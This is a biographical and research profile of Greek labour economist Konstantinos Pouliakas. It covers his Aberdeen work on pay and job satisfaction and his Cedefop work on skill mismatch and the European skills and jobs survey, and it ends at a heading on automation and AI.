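# Konstantinos Pouliakas: career and research from pay and job quality to skills, automation and AI

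## Education, posts and affiliations

Konstantinos Pouliakas is a Greek labour economist who studies the skills that jobs require and how far workers have them. Since April 2011 he has worked in Thessaloniki at the European Centre for the Development of Vocational Training (Cedefop), a European Union agency that researches training and the demand for skills. He previously worked at the University of Aberdeen, where he mostly studied pay and job satisfaction.

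In June 2026 Pouliakas told the Greek news agency ΑΠΕ-ΜΠΕ that 42% of European workers, and 51% in Greece, need to develop their knowledge and skills further to use artificial intelligence (AI) tools in their jobs (Καρδαμπίκης, *Πόσοι έτοιμοι είναι οι Ευρωπαίοι εργαζόμενοι για την αυξημένη παρουσία*, 2026). At a one-day conference that November he argued that AI speeds work up but that good work still takes critical thinking and training (emakedonia.gr, *Ημερίδα για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026).

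Pouliakas, who has no known degree or post in computer science, studies AI at work through surveys that measure how many people use it, for which tasks and after what training. He designed Cedefop's AI skills survey, which covered 5,342 workers in 11 EU countries, and presented its first results with Nicolas Becuwe of the research company Verian (Pouliakas and Becuwe (2024), in *AI and the EU skilling challenge*). He had earlier designed the European skills and jobs survey (ESJS), in which Cedefop repeatedly asks European workers about their skills, tasks and job requirements.

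### Oxford, Aberdeen and the doctorate

Pouliakas did postgraduate work at St Antony's College, Oxford, before moving to Scotland. The Org's entry *Konstantinos Pouliakas* lists the degree as an MPhil in economics, but The Org is a commercial staff directory and a weak source. The fuller biographies name only the college.

Pouliakas was a PhD student at the University of Aberdeen from 2003 to 2007 and a research fellow there from 2007 to 2011, according to *Socioeconomics Status and Labour Market Experiences*, a case study the university submitted to the UK's national assessment of university research. He took the doctorate within the Scottish Graduate Program in Economics, which several Scottish universities run together, and a European Union fellowship paid for all of it, according to IZA, the network of labour economists to which he belongs. IZA World of Labor, the network's series of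 short articles for policymakers, also dates the degree to 2007. It lists the degree as a "D.Phil", Oxford's name for a PhD, but Aberdeen awarded it.

None of these biographies give the title of his thesis. RePEc's *Konstantinos Pouliakas*, his entry in a large database of economics research, lists papers going back to 2005 but no thesis. The papers from his doctoral years are therefore the best available guide to what he was working on.

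While still a doctoral candidate, Pouliakas spent the summer of 2004 as an intern in the economic research department of the Bank of Greece, the country's central bank. There he and the Aberdeen economist Ioannis Theodossiou wrote a paper on whether low-paid Greek workers were less satisfied with their jobs than better-paid ones. The bank published a version in its *Economic Bulletin* in January 2005, and Aberdeen issued the work as a discussion paper, *Socio-Economic Differences in the Perceived Quality of High and Low-paid Jobs* (Pouliakas and Theodossiou, 2007).

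He was also a research intern at HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, and a research scholar at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). No biography gives dates for either position. When Cedefop announced his appointment, it described his time at the Bank of Greece and the Treasury as "short stints". These were probably placements he took as a student or young researcher.

### CELMR and Ioannis Theodossiou

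The Centre for European Labour Market Research (CELMR) is a research group in the University of Aberdeen Business School. In Pouliakas's time, its economists mostly used surveys of employees and households to study how pay, contracts and unemployment affect people's satisfaction and health. Theodossiou, a professor at Aberdeen since 1998, directs the centre and specialises in labour and health economics, according to the university. In 2004 Theodossiou also held a chair at the University of Macedonia in Thessaloniki.

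The two men published seven journal articles together between 2005 and 2013, according to the RePEc list. The first two, the Greek study and *Some are Punished and Some are Rewarded* (McCausland, Pouliakas and Theodossiou, 2005), appeared while Pouliakas was still a student. The latter examines whether performance-related pay, which depends on output, makes British employees more or less satisfied. The last, a review of the economics of health and safety at work, came out almost two years after Pouliakas left for Cedefop.

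Theodossiou coordinated three EU-funded projects around which the Aberdeen case study groups their research:

- SOCIOLD, which ran from 2002 to 2006 on about £1 million, dealt with the health of older workers. Researchers questioned 1,000 people aged 50 to 65 in each of six countries.
- EPICURUS ran over the same years on about £1.2 million and dealt with job satisfaction and quality of life. It had 1,000 respondents aged 18 to 65 in each of seven countries, and its grant supported both of the 2005 articles.
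- HEALTHatWORK, with about £788,000 for 2008 to 2011, dealt with accidents and illness at work. The team reviewed national surveys from 15 countries and ran new ones in the Netherlands, the UK and Poland.

At Aberdeen, long before he designed a survey for Cedefop, Pouliakas worked in a group that wrote questionnaires for workers and fielded them in several countries at once. This is probably the most direct link between his Aberdeen years and his later career, closer than any shared topic.

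There is no record that Theodossiou supervised Pouliakas's doctorate. RePEc Genealogy, a database of who advised whom in economics, lists Aberdeen as the source of the degree but gives no adviser. Aberdeen's case study describes the two as a professor and a doctoral student who did research together, and names no supervisor. The documents show Theodossiou only as a co-author and project coordinator.

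In its announcement, Cedefop says Pouliakas "led several projects" under the EU's research programmes, whereas Aberdeen names Theodossiou as coordinator of all three. Both may be right, since large EU projects usually have separate leaders for their parts, but neither institution says whether these did.

Pouliakas became a research fellow in 2007 and began to publish without Theodossiou. His sole-authored paper *Pay enough, don't pay too much or don't pay at all* (2008), which gives CELMR as his affiliation, examines the size of bonuses. He also wrote with Ilias Livanos on what Greek graduates earn by subject of degree, with Georgios Panos and Alexandros Zangelidis on people who hold two jobs, and with Nikolaos Theodoropoulos on absence from work. With Deborah Roberts and two other colleagues, he modelled the effect of immigration on three European regions. Most of his work was still about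 pay, but he was already studying education and the use of skills.

The bonus research brought Pouliakas his first recorded press coverage, in the Portuguese newspaper *Diário Económico* in February 2010. A year later, *The Scotsman* interviewed him, as did BBC radio's *Business Scotland* for a programme on whether bonuses are bad for people.

### The IZA fellowship and university teaching

Pouliakas became an IZA research fellow in September 2009, while employed at Aberdeen. IZA, whose full German name means "research institute for the future of work", has its own staff in Bonn and built up a worldwide network of labour economists. Fellows belong to this network but keep their jobs elsewhere and receive no salary for the fellowship. They can circulate new research in IZA's discussion paper series before a journal has accepted it.

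RePEc lists 19 IZA discussion papers under his name from 2009 to 2025, 12 of them from 2014 or later, when he was on Cedefop's staff. Discussion papers give their authors' own conclusions, whereas Cedefop reports are publications of the agency. Much of his work on mismatch and automation is in discussion papers, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the view of an EU body.

The IZA institute in Bonn is now in liquidation. Its network continues as the IZA@LISER Network, coordinated by the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research (LISER). So the affiliation listed for Pouliakas at IZA World of Labor, "IZA, Germany", is out of date.

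Teaching has been a sideline to his research. Before joining Cedefop, he taught economics at Aberdeen, the University of Cyprus and the University of Macedonia. IZA World of Labor lists him as an invited assistant professor at Cyprus. He later taught at Roma Tre University in Rome, where his title was "Invited Professor" according to IZA's biography and "Honorary Professor" according to IZA World of Labor's. The Org dates the Roma Tre post to May 2017 only.

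He is still an honorary senior lecturer at Aberdeen, a post he has held since October 2011, according to The Org. His RePEc entry divides his affiliation into 80% Cedefop, 10% CELMR and 10% the IZA network. These percentages are weights for crediting his publications to institutions, not shares of his working hours.

### Cedefop

Cedefop does research and gathers statistics on vocational education and training, which prepares people for particular occupations. It studies apprenticeships, courses for adults and the recognition of qualifications across borders. It also studies the labour market. It forecasts which skills employers will need, analyses online job advertisements, publishes an index of national skills systems and surveys workers. Its audience is mainly governments, EU institutions, employers' associations and trade unions. Cedefop's *AI skills as a competitive advantage for Europe*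 (2026) announces a conference for these groups on why AI has so far been slow to yield tangible gains for firms and economies, and whether better skills would help.

Pouliakas joined Cedefop's Research and Policy Analysis team in April, according to a Cedefop notice that gives no year. The Org gives 2011, which fits the end of his Aberdeen fellowship. His initial tasks were to anticipate and evaluate skill needs in key sectors of the European economy and to work on skill mismatch in companies, meaning gaps between the skills or qualifications workers have and those their jobs need.

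The second assignment became the main focus of his career. IZA's undated biography describes him as "Expert on Skills and Labour Markets", lead expert for Cedefop's projects on skill mismatch and the future of work, and leader of a team named "Skills and Work". It credits him with two waves of the ESJS, while the other Cedefop-era biographies that mention the survey credit him with three, so it must be the oldest of them.

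The Delphi Economic Forum's *Konstantinos Pouliakas*, a speaker's biography for an annual policy conference in Greece, gives the same job title. The page seems to be from the April 2025 meeting, where he spoke in a session on the Greek labour market. His team is still "Skills and Work", but the biography now describes its research as being on how digitalisation and AI affect the future of work, and refers to the mismatch project in the past tense.

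The wording had changed again by 2026, when the Delphi Economic Forum's *Konstantinos Pouliakas* described him as "Expert on AI, skills and labour markets" and called his team "Skills and Workplaces". In November 2026 emakedonia.gr called him a "Senior Expert". It is unclear whether Cedefop reorganised the team or only renamed it, and a newspaper's use of "senior" is weak evidence of a promotion. The addition of AI to his job title does match Cedefop's own programme, which now includes a project called "AI futures of work". The project covers how AI and other digital technologies change the demand for skills and create mismatches, as well as newer ways of working such as platform and remote jobs.

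His duties at Cedefop include bringing together other researchers' work. The agency held a workshop in Thessaloniki in December 2024 where its staff and outside experts presented studies of digital technology and skill mismatch, most of them based on the second ESJS. Pouliakas and the economist Giulia Santangelo edited a related volume, *Human-centred digital transitions and skill mismatches in European workplaces*, which Cedefop lists as a 2026 publication. He also helped develop the first European survey of teachers in vocational schools.

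### Advisory work

Alongside his Cedefop post, Pouliakas has been a scientific adviser to the European Commission, the International Labour Organization (ILO, the United Nations agency for work), the World Economic Forum and the Greek government. The 2025 Delphi biography describes this work most fully and gives its subjects as skill mismatch and skills anticipation, which means working out in advance which skills an economy will need. He also took part in several technical support programmes that helped EU countries build their own capacity to forecast labour demand and match workers to jobs.

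These claims come mainly from speaker and author profiles, which people usually write or approve themselves, and the profiles give no dates for the appointments. IZA World of Labor's profile independently lists the work for the World Economic Forum and for Commission projects on skills. The Delphi Economic Forum is the only source for his work for the ILO and the Greek government, and it does not specify which ministry or programme he advised.

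## Research on pay and job quality at Aberdeen

At Aberdeen, Pouliakas studied what makes a job good for the person doing it, and whether tying pay to performance helps. Economists traditionally inferred what people value from their choices. Pouliakas and his co-authors instead used job satisfaction, which workers report in surveys as a number on a scale. McCausland and colleagues defended the measure by pointing to older studies that linked it to quitting, absence and productivity. They also acknowledged that people adapt to their circumstances, so a bad job may stop feeling bad.

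Standard economic theory predicts that performance-related pay makes no difference to job satisfaction. Employers have to pay more to make up for the extra effort and risk, so workers end up about as well off as on a fixed salary. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argued instead that a reward reduces people's enjoyment of the work itself if it feels controlling and increases it if it feels supportive.

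*Confronting Objections to Performance Pay* (Pouliakas and Theodossiou, 2009) lists Pouliakas's doctoral thesis as *Socio-economic effects on employee well-being*. The thesis's full title closely follows that of the EPICURUS project, so the doctorate probably grew out of that work.

### EPICURUS and HEALTHatWORK

The EPICURUS team ran its survey in August and September 2004 in Denmark, Finland, France, Greece, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK. They chose employees without university degrees in lower- and middle-skilled jobs, and left out farming and fishing. The 1,002 British respondents answered online.

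General household surveys include few questions about the work itself, but EPICURUS respondents reported whether their jobs were repetitive or tiring, how much freedom they had and how good their physical surroundings were. They also rated 13 aspects of the job from 1 to 10.

According to the University of Aberdeen, researchers in the later HEALTHatWORK project concluded that workers often know less than their employers about the dangers of a job, particularly in accident-prone occupations. This undermines the idea that markets reward risk, since workers who don't know that a job is dangerous can't ask for extra pay to do it. They also found that people who have an accident or fall ill through work are more likely to become unemployed or leave the labour market early.

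### The selection problem

Suppose a survey finds that workers on bonuses are happier than workers on fixed salaries. The bonuses may have made them happier, but people who like risk may also have chosen bonus jobs, and they might have been just as happy without the bonus. This selection problem can hide harm as well as exaggerate benefits. For example, people who expect little from life may end up in low-paid jobs and be easy to satisfy, which would make those jobs look better than they are.

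Researchers can compare workers of the same age, education and occupation, but household surveys rarely measure expectations or appetite for risk. McCausland and colleagues therefore used the economist James Heckman's two-step correction.

They first estimated each worker's chance of receiving performance pay. Besides the usual characteristics, they used three facts about the household: whether it had a company car, whether the worker's partner worked part-time, and how many durable goods such as dishwashers it owned. They then analysed satisfaction separately for workers with and without performance pay, adding a correction term to each analysis. For a worker with performance pay, the term is

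φ(s) / Φ(s)

where s is the worker's score from the first step, φ(s) is the height of the normal bell curve at that score, and Φ(s) is the area to its left, which equals the predicted chance of performance pay. The term is large for people who receive performance pay although their measured characteristics made it unlikely. Something unmeasured probably drew them to it, and the correction estimates how far such traits go with higher or lower satisfaction.

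The method assumes that the unmeasured influences follow a bell curve and that the household facts affect job satisfaction only through the type and amount of pay. The second assumption is questionable because workers may enjoy a company car for its own sake. The paper's statistical tests showed no sign of such a direct effect, but such tests cannot rule it out.

### Low pay in Greece and Europe

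Two theories make opposite predictions about low-paid jobs. Adam Smith argued that employers must pay more for unpleasant work, so in a competitive market low-paid jobs should be more pleasant. According to dual labour market theory, barriers keep some workers in jobs that are both badly paid and bad in other respects.

Pouliakas and Theodossiou tested this for Greece with the European Community Household Panel, an annual survey of the same households from 1994 to 2001. They used 20,785 responses from 5,314 employees. They classed anyone earning less than two-thirds of the median hourly wage as low-paid, about 17% of the sample. The low-paid rated their jobs at 3.17 on average on a six-point scale, compared with 4.02 for everyone else.

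To explain this gap in satisfaction, the authors adapted wage decomposition, a method that splits a pay gap into explained and unexplained parts. Measured differences between the two groups accounted for nearly 90% of the gap, and pay was the largest of them. After they controlled for these differences, including the wage itself, and corrected for selection, low pay still lowered satisfaction by 0.138 standard deviations. The low-paid were less satisfied mainly with their pay and the type of work, which favours the dual labour market theory.

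The selection correction is again open to doubt. Here it relied on the number of rooms per person at home and on amenities such as hot water, which assumes that a comfortable home has no direct effect on job satisfaction. The definition of low pay is also a problem because it depends on the wage, which is already a control, so the estimate measures only an extra drop in satisfaction below the threshold.

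The authors also estimated that a worker would need about 1,400 drachmas more an hour to make up for being in low-paid work. Their coefficients don't seem to support this figure. Because the model uses the logarithm of pay, dividing the low-pay effect of 0.138 by the pay effect of 0.409 gives a rise of about 40%. That is roughly 330 drachmas on the average low wage of 826, or 815 on the average higher wage of 2,034. The authors did advise caution about their calculation.

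Pouliakas and Theodossiou then compared six countries, using the same survey for 1996 to 2001. The effects in the table are roughly in standard deviations of job satisfaction.

| Country | Share of employees who were low-paid | Effect of low pay on satisfaction | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 17.5% | −0.158 | Yes |
| Spain | 17.8% | −0.307 | Yes |
| Finland | 11.1% | −0.167 | Yes |
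| UK | 20.2% | 0.009 | No |
| France | 14.3% | −0.006 | No |
| Denmark | 10.0% | 0.004 | No |

The UK had the largest share of low-paid workers, but they were not measurably less satisfied with their jobs overall than higher-paid workers. They were less happy with their pay and job security, but not with the type of work or the hours, which mattered more to their overall satisfaction. The paper concluded that the European Commission was wrong to treat low-paid jobs as bad jobs everywhere.

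Earlier researchers had found that low-paid British workers were more satisfied than others. Pouliakas and Theodossiou attributed this to selection, but their evidence is weak because their test detected selection only in Spain and Finland.

### Performance pay and job satisfaction

For the 2005 study, McCausland and colleagues used the British Household Panel Survey, which interviews people in about 5,500 households every year. They took 26,585 responses from 1998 to 2001. About 16% came from people who said they received performance-related pay.

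After the corrections, predicted satisfaction averaged 5.24 out of 7 with performance pay and 5.31 without it. Performance pay was associated with lower satisfaction among most workers, but higher satisfaction among those earning more than about £10.80 an hour in 1991 prices, roughly the top tenth. The authors suggested that low-paid workers find such schemes controlling, while high earners see them as recognition. They did not test this explanation.

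The £10.80 figure is only a rough guide. It is the point where two lines cross, one for each type of pay, and their slopes depend on the effect of wages on satisfaction, which was not statistically significant in either group. The survey question also combined commissions, merit pay and other schemes that may affect people differently.

In 2009 Pouliakas and Theodossiou used the same survey again, with 57,438 responses from 1998 to 2005. This time they separated individual performance pay from bonuses and profit sharing. They also dealt with selection differently, by comparing each person's satisfaction in years with and without a given type of pay. This removes the influence of stable traits, such as a lasting taste for risk, but not of things that change at the same time as pay, such as a new manager.

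Only bonuses and profit sharing were associated with higher overall satisfaction. Individual performance pay had no significant effect, as standard theory predicts. Results from the British EPICURUS sample were similar, with end-of-year bonuses in particular linked to higher satisfaction. Workers on individual performance pay were less satisfied with their hours and stress levels but no less satisfied with the work itself, which is evidence against the concern that such pay destroys people's enjoyment of their jobs.

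The researchers also used the EPICURUS questions to look at which jobs suit which kind of pay. Discretionary bonuses did more for satisfaction in jobs with a lot of autonomy, individual performance pay did more for people on permanent contracts, and performance bonuses did less for people who worked in teams. These findings are more tentative than the main result. They come from about 1,000 people interviewed once, and the researchers tried many combinations of job and pay, so some could have looked significant by chance.

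### The size of bonuses

Pouliakas next asked whether the size of a bonus, as a share of salary, affects job satisfaction. For the version published in the journal *Kyklos* in 2010, Pouliakas used the British survey from 1998 to 2007 and again allowed for stable differences between people. Satisfaction rose only with "generous" bonuses, mainly in skilled, non-unionised private-sector jobs. Losing a bonus from one year to the next lowered satisfaction, and the benefit of receiving one tended to fade, possibly because people got used to it.

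An employer who introduces a bonus may therefore raise morale temporarily and then be obliged to keep paying it. The study is observational, however, and large bonuses often follow good years, which may please workers for other reasons.

In a 2008 draft that covered two fewer years, Pouliakas had made the stronger claim that relatively small bonuses significantly reduce satisfaction. Chung-An Chen later tested the idea with the US General Social Survey and found that small performance payments can increase effort, such as hours worked, but may lower job satisfaction.

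### The cost of a temporary contract

Temporary workers may get used to insecurity, so their reported job satisfaction could understate how much it harms them. In *Measuring the Utility Cost of Temporary Employment Contracts Before Adaptation*, Pouliakas and Theodossiou (2010) tried to measure this harm before people adapt. They used conjoint analysis, in which people judge invented jobs that differ in several features at once. The researchers decide which contract each invented job has, so a respondent's personality cannot determine the type of contract, as it can in real life.

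As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a respondent rates three jobs out of 10:

| Invented job | Contract | Hourly pay | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Permanent | €10 | 7 |
| B | Permanent | €12 | 8 |
| C | Temporary | €10 | 5.5 |

Jobs A and B differ only in pay, and €2 more raises the rating by 1 point, so each euro is worth 0.5 points. Jobs A and C differ only in the contract, and the temporary one lowers the rating by 1.5 points. The pay rise that would offset the temporary contract is the contract's effect divided by the effect of one euro, with the sign reversed:

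−(−1.5) / 0.5 = €3 an hour

This respondent would rate a temporary job at €13 the same as a permanent job at €10. In a real study, researchers estimate the two effects from many people's ratings of many jobs.

The respondents were low-skilled employees in seven European countries. Those with permanent contracts wanted significantly higher wages to accept a temporary job, while temporary workers had no preference between the two types of contract. Pouliakas and Theodossiou concluded that people have a "psychological immune system" that protects their well-being from threats such as job insecurity.

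Selection could also explain this result. People who don't mind insecurity may be more willing to take temporary jobs, in which case they had nothing to adapt to. Conjoint analysis removes selection from the invented jobs, but respondents still chose the real jobs that they hold as permanent or temporary workers. People may also require a smaller or larger premium when a real job is at stake.

### The Hutton Review and press coverage

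The research on performance pay reached British policy through the Hutton Review of Fair Pay in the Public Sector, which the prime minister and chancellor commissioned in June 2010. In its final report, in March 2011, the review recommended linking senior public servants' pay to their performance. It argued that the case for this was much stronger for them than for other staff, because performance pay is associated with greater satisfaction among people in autonomous jobs on permanent contracts. The University of Aberdeen traces the point about satisfaction to the 2009 article.

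The article is a weak basis for the recommendation. The autonomy result was about discretionary bonuses and the permanent-contract result was about individual performance pay, but the review treats them as one finding about performance pay. Both came from the EPICURUS survey of lower- and middle-skilled workers, so they are a poor guide to senior officials.

The university gave this account of the article's influence in its submission to the national research assessment, where it had an interest in showing that its work mattered. It says the review incorporated recommendations from the research, but the evidence it gives is a citation on one page. It also reports that the European Commission cited EPICURUS in its 2011 review of employment and social developments, and that a report for the Commission on the costs of workplace accidents quoted the HEALTHatWORK research.

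The press was more interested in small bonuses. *Diário Económico* ran the headline "Bónus de baixo valor desmotivam trabalhadores" ("Low-value bonuses demotivate workers"), which is closer to the 2008 draft than to the published version. The Russian outlet *Elite Trader* also covered the research.

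## Skill mismatch and the European skills and jobs survey

At Cedefop, Pouliakas moved from studying pay and job quality to studying the skills that jobs require. Standard labour statistics record people's highest qualification and their occupation, which is too little information for this purpose. People with the same degree can differ widely in what they can do, and jobs with the same title can require different skills. A qualification also reflects what someone learned years ago, and the job may have changed since.

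The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already tested adults' literacy and numeracy in its Survey of Adult Skills. Pouliakas used those data in a 2015 discussion paper on job complexity, listed in EconPapers' *Details about Konstantinos Pouliakas*. But tests can cover only a few general skills. Cedefop wanted to know about many more, and about how well they fitted people's jobs. It presents its survey as the first in Europe dedicated to that question in *ESJS*, its description of the data.

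### Types of mismatch

"Skill mismatch" covers several problems, and one person can have more than one. Anna, an invented worker, has a master's degree in statistics and works as a payroll clerk.

A university graduate whose job requires only a secondary-school certificate is overeducated. She may not have skills to spare, though, since she may have learned little at university. Economists use a separate term, skill underutilisation, for abilities that a job does not use.

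Anna's employer then installs payroll software that she cannot use properly. She now has a skill gap, because she lacks a skill her job needs. She is also still overeducated, since a statistics degree does not teach anyone to run a payroll system.

The employer advertises for a specialist in the new software and finds no qualified applicants, even at the going wage. This is a skill shortage, a problem with the vacancy rather than with Anna. Shortages are hard to measure because a vacancy may also stay open when the pay is too low.

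Skills obsolescence is the loss of a skill's value over time. Anna's statistical programming skills decline because she never uses them, and her skill with the old payroll software becomes worthless once the firm replaces it.

Training could close Anna's skill gap, but another degree would not fix her overeducation. For that, she needs either a more demanding job or an employer who makes her current job more demanding.

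### The first wave

The polling company Ipsos MORI and its partners ran the first wave of the ESJS between 7 March and 26 June 2014. They questioned 48,676 employees aged 24 to 65 in the 28 countries then in the EU, 39,522 online and 9,154 by telephone, according to Pouliakas's *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market* (2018). Most countries had 1,000 to 1,500 respondents. Germany, France, Poland, Spain and the UK had about 4,000 each, while Malta, Cyprus and Luxembourg had 500 each, all interviewed by telephone.

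The questionnaire recorded each person's education, age, occupation, industry and type of contract. Respondents then rated how important various skills were for doing their job, from 0 (not at all important) to 10 (essential). There were eleven:

- literacy, numeracy and computer skills, for which they also reported the level their job needed;
- technical, communication, teamwork, foreign-language and customer-handling skills;
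- problem-solving, learning, and planning and organisation.

Other survey questions covered how often people did routine tasks, worked autonomously or learned on the job. About 14,097 respondents also gave a job title or described their work in their own words, and Pouliakas later used these answers to estimate automation risk.

Cedefop reports that about 30% of employees had qualifications that did not match their jobs, and 45% believed that their skills could be better developed or used at work. According to Cedefop's summary of the results, 41% of employees needed only basic literacy in their jobs, and 33% needed basic computer skills or none. Over a third of jobs in hotels and restaurants, transport, and wholesale and retail had stagnant skill needs.

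Cedefop also cites an estimate that skill mismatch lowers EU labour productivity by 2%. This figure is less secure than the others because a survey of employees does not measure what they produce, so the estimate depends on further assumptions about how mismatch affects output.

### The second and third waves

The second wave shifted the focus to digital technology. Its designers inferred the skills needed from the tasks people did, such as reading, writing, calculating, physical work and dealing with others, rather than from importance ratings. They also asked whether new technology had changed workers' tasks and whether workers had trained in response.

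| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | March–June 2014 | May–August 2021 | Contract signed December 2025 |
| Countries | 28 EU members | 27 EU members, Norway and Iceland | 27 EU members, plus Norway and Iceland if the budget allows |
| Ages | 24–65 | 25–64 | Not in the contract notice |
| Respondents | 48,676 | 46,213 | Not in the contract notice |
| Online / telephone | 39,522 / 9,154 | 30,701 / 15,512 | Not in the contract notice |
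| Contractor | Ipsos MORI | Kantar Public | Verian |
| Main subject | Causes and development of skill mismatch | Digitalisation, changing tasks and training | Digital and AI technologies, skills and competitiveness |

Cedefop tested the second questionnaire on 180 people in six countries in 2020, then ran a pilot of about 40 interviews per country in February 2021. In 2023 it worked with the European Training Foundation, another EU agency, to extend the survey to six countries near the EU.

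It is risky to read differences between the 2014 and 2021 surveys as trends, because the UK had left the EU, the questions were different, and the second survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Cedefop invited bids for the third wave in July 2025. It wants data on how digital and AI technologies affect the competitiveness of workplaces, and what part mismatch and training play. Verian, formerly Kantar Public, won the contract, according to Cedefop's *3rd European skills and jobs survey* (2025). The contract runs for an initial 24 months, and Cedefop can renew it twice, for an estimated total of 48 months and a maximum value of €2 million.

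### What the answers can show

Employees know what they do at work, and no research team could observe nearly 50,000 of them. But the survey also asks them for judgments. Someone who rates problem-solving at 9 may have a demanding job or may tend to give high ratings. If people in different countries use the rating scale differently, a small gap between two national averages may not reflect a real difference. An employee might also say she has all the skills she needs because she has not noticed what new software can do.

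The way the survey companies recruited respondents is another source of doubt. The first wave used quota sampling, in which a company recruits people until it has enough in each category, such as sex or age group. In a random sample, everyone has a known chance of being selected, so researchers can calculate a margin of error. For a simple random sample of 500 people, it is at most about 4.4 percentage points either way. Researchers can't rely on the same calculation for a quota sample, because the people who agree to take part may be unusual in ways that the quotas do not cover. For example, members of online panels may be more at ease with computers than other people of the same age and education, which matters in a survey about digital skills.

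Pouliakas notes that Cedefop compared the first wave of the ESJS with the OECD's survey and a European survey of working conditions, both of which used random samples, and found comparable results on similar questions. Cedefop could not use this comparison to check questions that appeared only in the ESJS.

The second wave had a better design. It included a random sample of about 500 people in each country, mostly reached by dialling random telephone numbers, and used quotas only for the additional online respondents. In Cyprus and Malta, all interviews were by telephone. Statisticians weighted the answers to match official employment data and adjusted for differences between the telephone and online groups. Still, two-thirds of respondents came from online panels.

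Neither wave can measure skill shortages directly, since employees do not know which vacancies their employers fail to fill. The survey also leaves out unemployed people, some of whom may have the most serious mismatches.

### Pouliakas's part in the survey

IZA credits Pouliakas with designing the first two waves and steering their data collection. According to his own 2018 paper, Cedefop financed and developed the first wave with a network of experts, the OECD and Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions.

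His role in the second wave is better documented. Cedefop names him and his colleague Marco Serafini as the original developers of the concept and the main English questionnaire, with support from outside experts. The two also managed the project. Kantar Public helped develop and test the questions, translated them and did the fieldwork.

Pouliakas drafted Cedefop's main report on the results, *Setting Europe on course for a human digital transition* (2022), and Jasper van Loo reviewed it. In its account of the project, Cedefop also credits Kantar with a first analysis and draft.

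The 2026 Delphi Economic Forum biography describes the development of three waves of the survey as his "proudest achievement". For the third wave, this can refer to planning and design but hardly to a finished survey, because Cedefop signed the contract only in December 2025.

### Research with Seamus McGuinness

Pouliakas's main academic collaborator on mismatch has been Seamus McGuinness of the Economic and Social Research Institute in Dublin. With their colleague Paul Redmond, they reviewed the field in *How Useful Is the Concept of Skills Mismatch?* (2017). The *Journal of Economic Surveys* published a version in 2018, and EconPapers records 88 citations of it, more than for any other work by Pouliakas.

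The three economists argued that the term "skill mismatch" is too broad to guide policy unless people specify which type they mean. They used the ESJS to examine how often different types occur together. They also read the European Commission's recommendations to individual countries and found little attention to overeducation and unused skills. When the Commission did address mismatch, its advice was vague or concerned the types with the least supporting evidence.

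Whether a worker counts as mismatched depends partly on how researchers measure it. They can ask workers what qualification their job requires, use experts' assessments of each occupation, or compare workers with the typical qualification in their occupation. If most payroll clerks in Anna's country had master's degrees, she would count as well matched under the last method, even though the work had not become harder.

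McGuinness and Pouliakas had already used the first wave to study why overeducated workers earn less than people with similar qualifications in matching jobs. Their paper, *Deconstructing Theories of Overeducation in Europe*, appeared as an IZA discussion paper in 2016 and in a Cedefop-IZA volume on skill mismatch in 2017. They used wage decomposition, whose standard form is

ln W̄ₘ − ln W̄ₒ = (X̄ₘ − X̄ₒ)βₘ + X̄ₒ(βₘ − βₒ)

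The letter m stands for matched workers and o for overeducated ones. The left-hand side is the pay gap, the difference between the two groups' average log wages. X̄ is a group's average on each measured characteristic, such as experience or the skills the job needs, and β is how much each characteristic adds to log pay in that group. X̄ also includes a constant, which captures any difference in basic pay.

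The first term on the right is the explained part of the gap, which arises because the groups have different characteristics, valued at the rates matched workers receive. The second is the unexplained part, which arises because the groups are paid differently for the same characteristics.

As an invented example, suppose the gap is 0.18, meaning that matched workers earn about 20% more. Matched workers' jobs average 8 out of 10 for complexity, and overeducated workers' jobs average 6. If each point adds 0.05 to matched workers' log pay, complexity explains (8 − 6) × 0.05 = 0.10 of the gap. The other 0.08 is unexplained.

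Researchers who have data on many characteristics can add up the contribution of each group of characteristics and so compare rival theories. Overeducated workers may have less experience or weaker skills than their qualifications suggest. They may have taken a poor job because they or their employers lacked information, or accepted lower pay in return for other benefits. Or their jobs may not use what they know.

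Workers' education and experience and the skill needs of their jobs both helped explain the pay penalty for overeducation. Among university graduates, poor information accounted for a significant part of the penalty. Among workers with medium-level qualifications, the characteristics and low skill content of their jobs explained most of it. There was little sign that overeducated workers had accepted lower pay in return for other benefits. Pouliakas's earlier research on low-paid jobs in Greece had also cast doubt on the idea that jobs with lower pay are better in other ways.

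The factors that explain the penalty do not necessarily cause it. Low skill content unsurprisingly accounts for much of the penalty, because it is close to what overeducation means. A survey of workers can also capture poor information only indirectly. The explained part also changes if researchers value the differences at overeducated workers' rates instead.

### The 2026 volume

In October 2023 Cedefop offered researchers first access to the individual responses from the second wave. *Human-centred digital transitions and skill mismatches in European workplaces* (Pouliakas and Santangelo, 2026) contains ten of the resulting studies. Pouliakas co-wrote two of them. The volume is a working paper of preliminary findings and does not necessarily reflect Cedefop's views.

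Ziyue Zhu and Tianyu Yang of Maastricht University studied whether rapid digitalisation causes mismatch. Workers whose jobs became more digital may have differed from others beforehand, so Zhu and Yang combined the strictness of each country's COVID-19 rules with each occupation's exposure to AI to predict whose work the pandemic would change most. They estimated that faster digitalisation made workers 39.7 percentage points more likely to want computer training, 17.5 points less likely to have underused skills, and 53 points less likely to view digital technology positively.

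These effects are very large, and they depend on the strong assumption that strict rules affected people in AI-exposed occupations differently only by making their work more digital. Lockdowns may also have isolated those workers or changed how much work they had.

Pouliakas's two chapters are about training. In one, he, McGuinness and three others found that workers whose jobs had both lost and gained tasks through new technology were over 26 percentage points more likely to have trained in the previous year than workers unaffected by it. In the other, he, Santangelo and two European Commission researchers found that about 13% of EU workers had a significant digital skills mismatch. People who feared that technology could automate part of their job were more likely to train in digital skills. Fear may have motivated them to train, but training may also have made them more fearful by teaching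 them what the technology could do.

In another chapter, McGuinness and four colleagues returned to skill shortages, which they say are the subject of only 5% of mismatch research although they are policymakers' main concern. They used the survey to identify jobs with characteristics that probably make them hard to fill, and compared the results with online job advertisements. By this measure, about 3.5% of EU jobs face a "potential" shortage, with high rates among science, engineering, computing and teaching professionals. The shortages are "potential" because the researchers inferred them from the jobs' characteristics and did not observe employers failing to hire.

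## How the work turned to automation and AI

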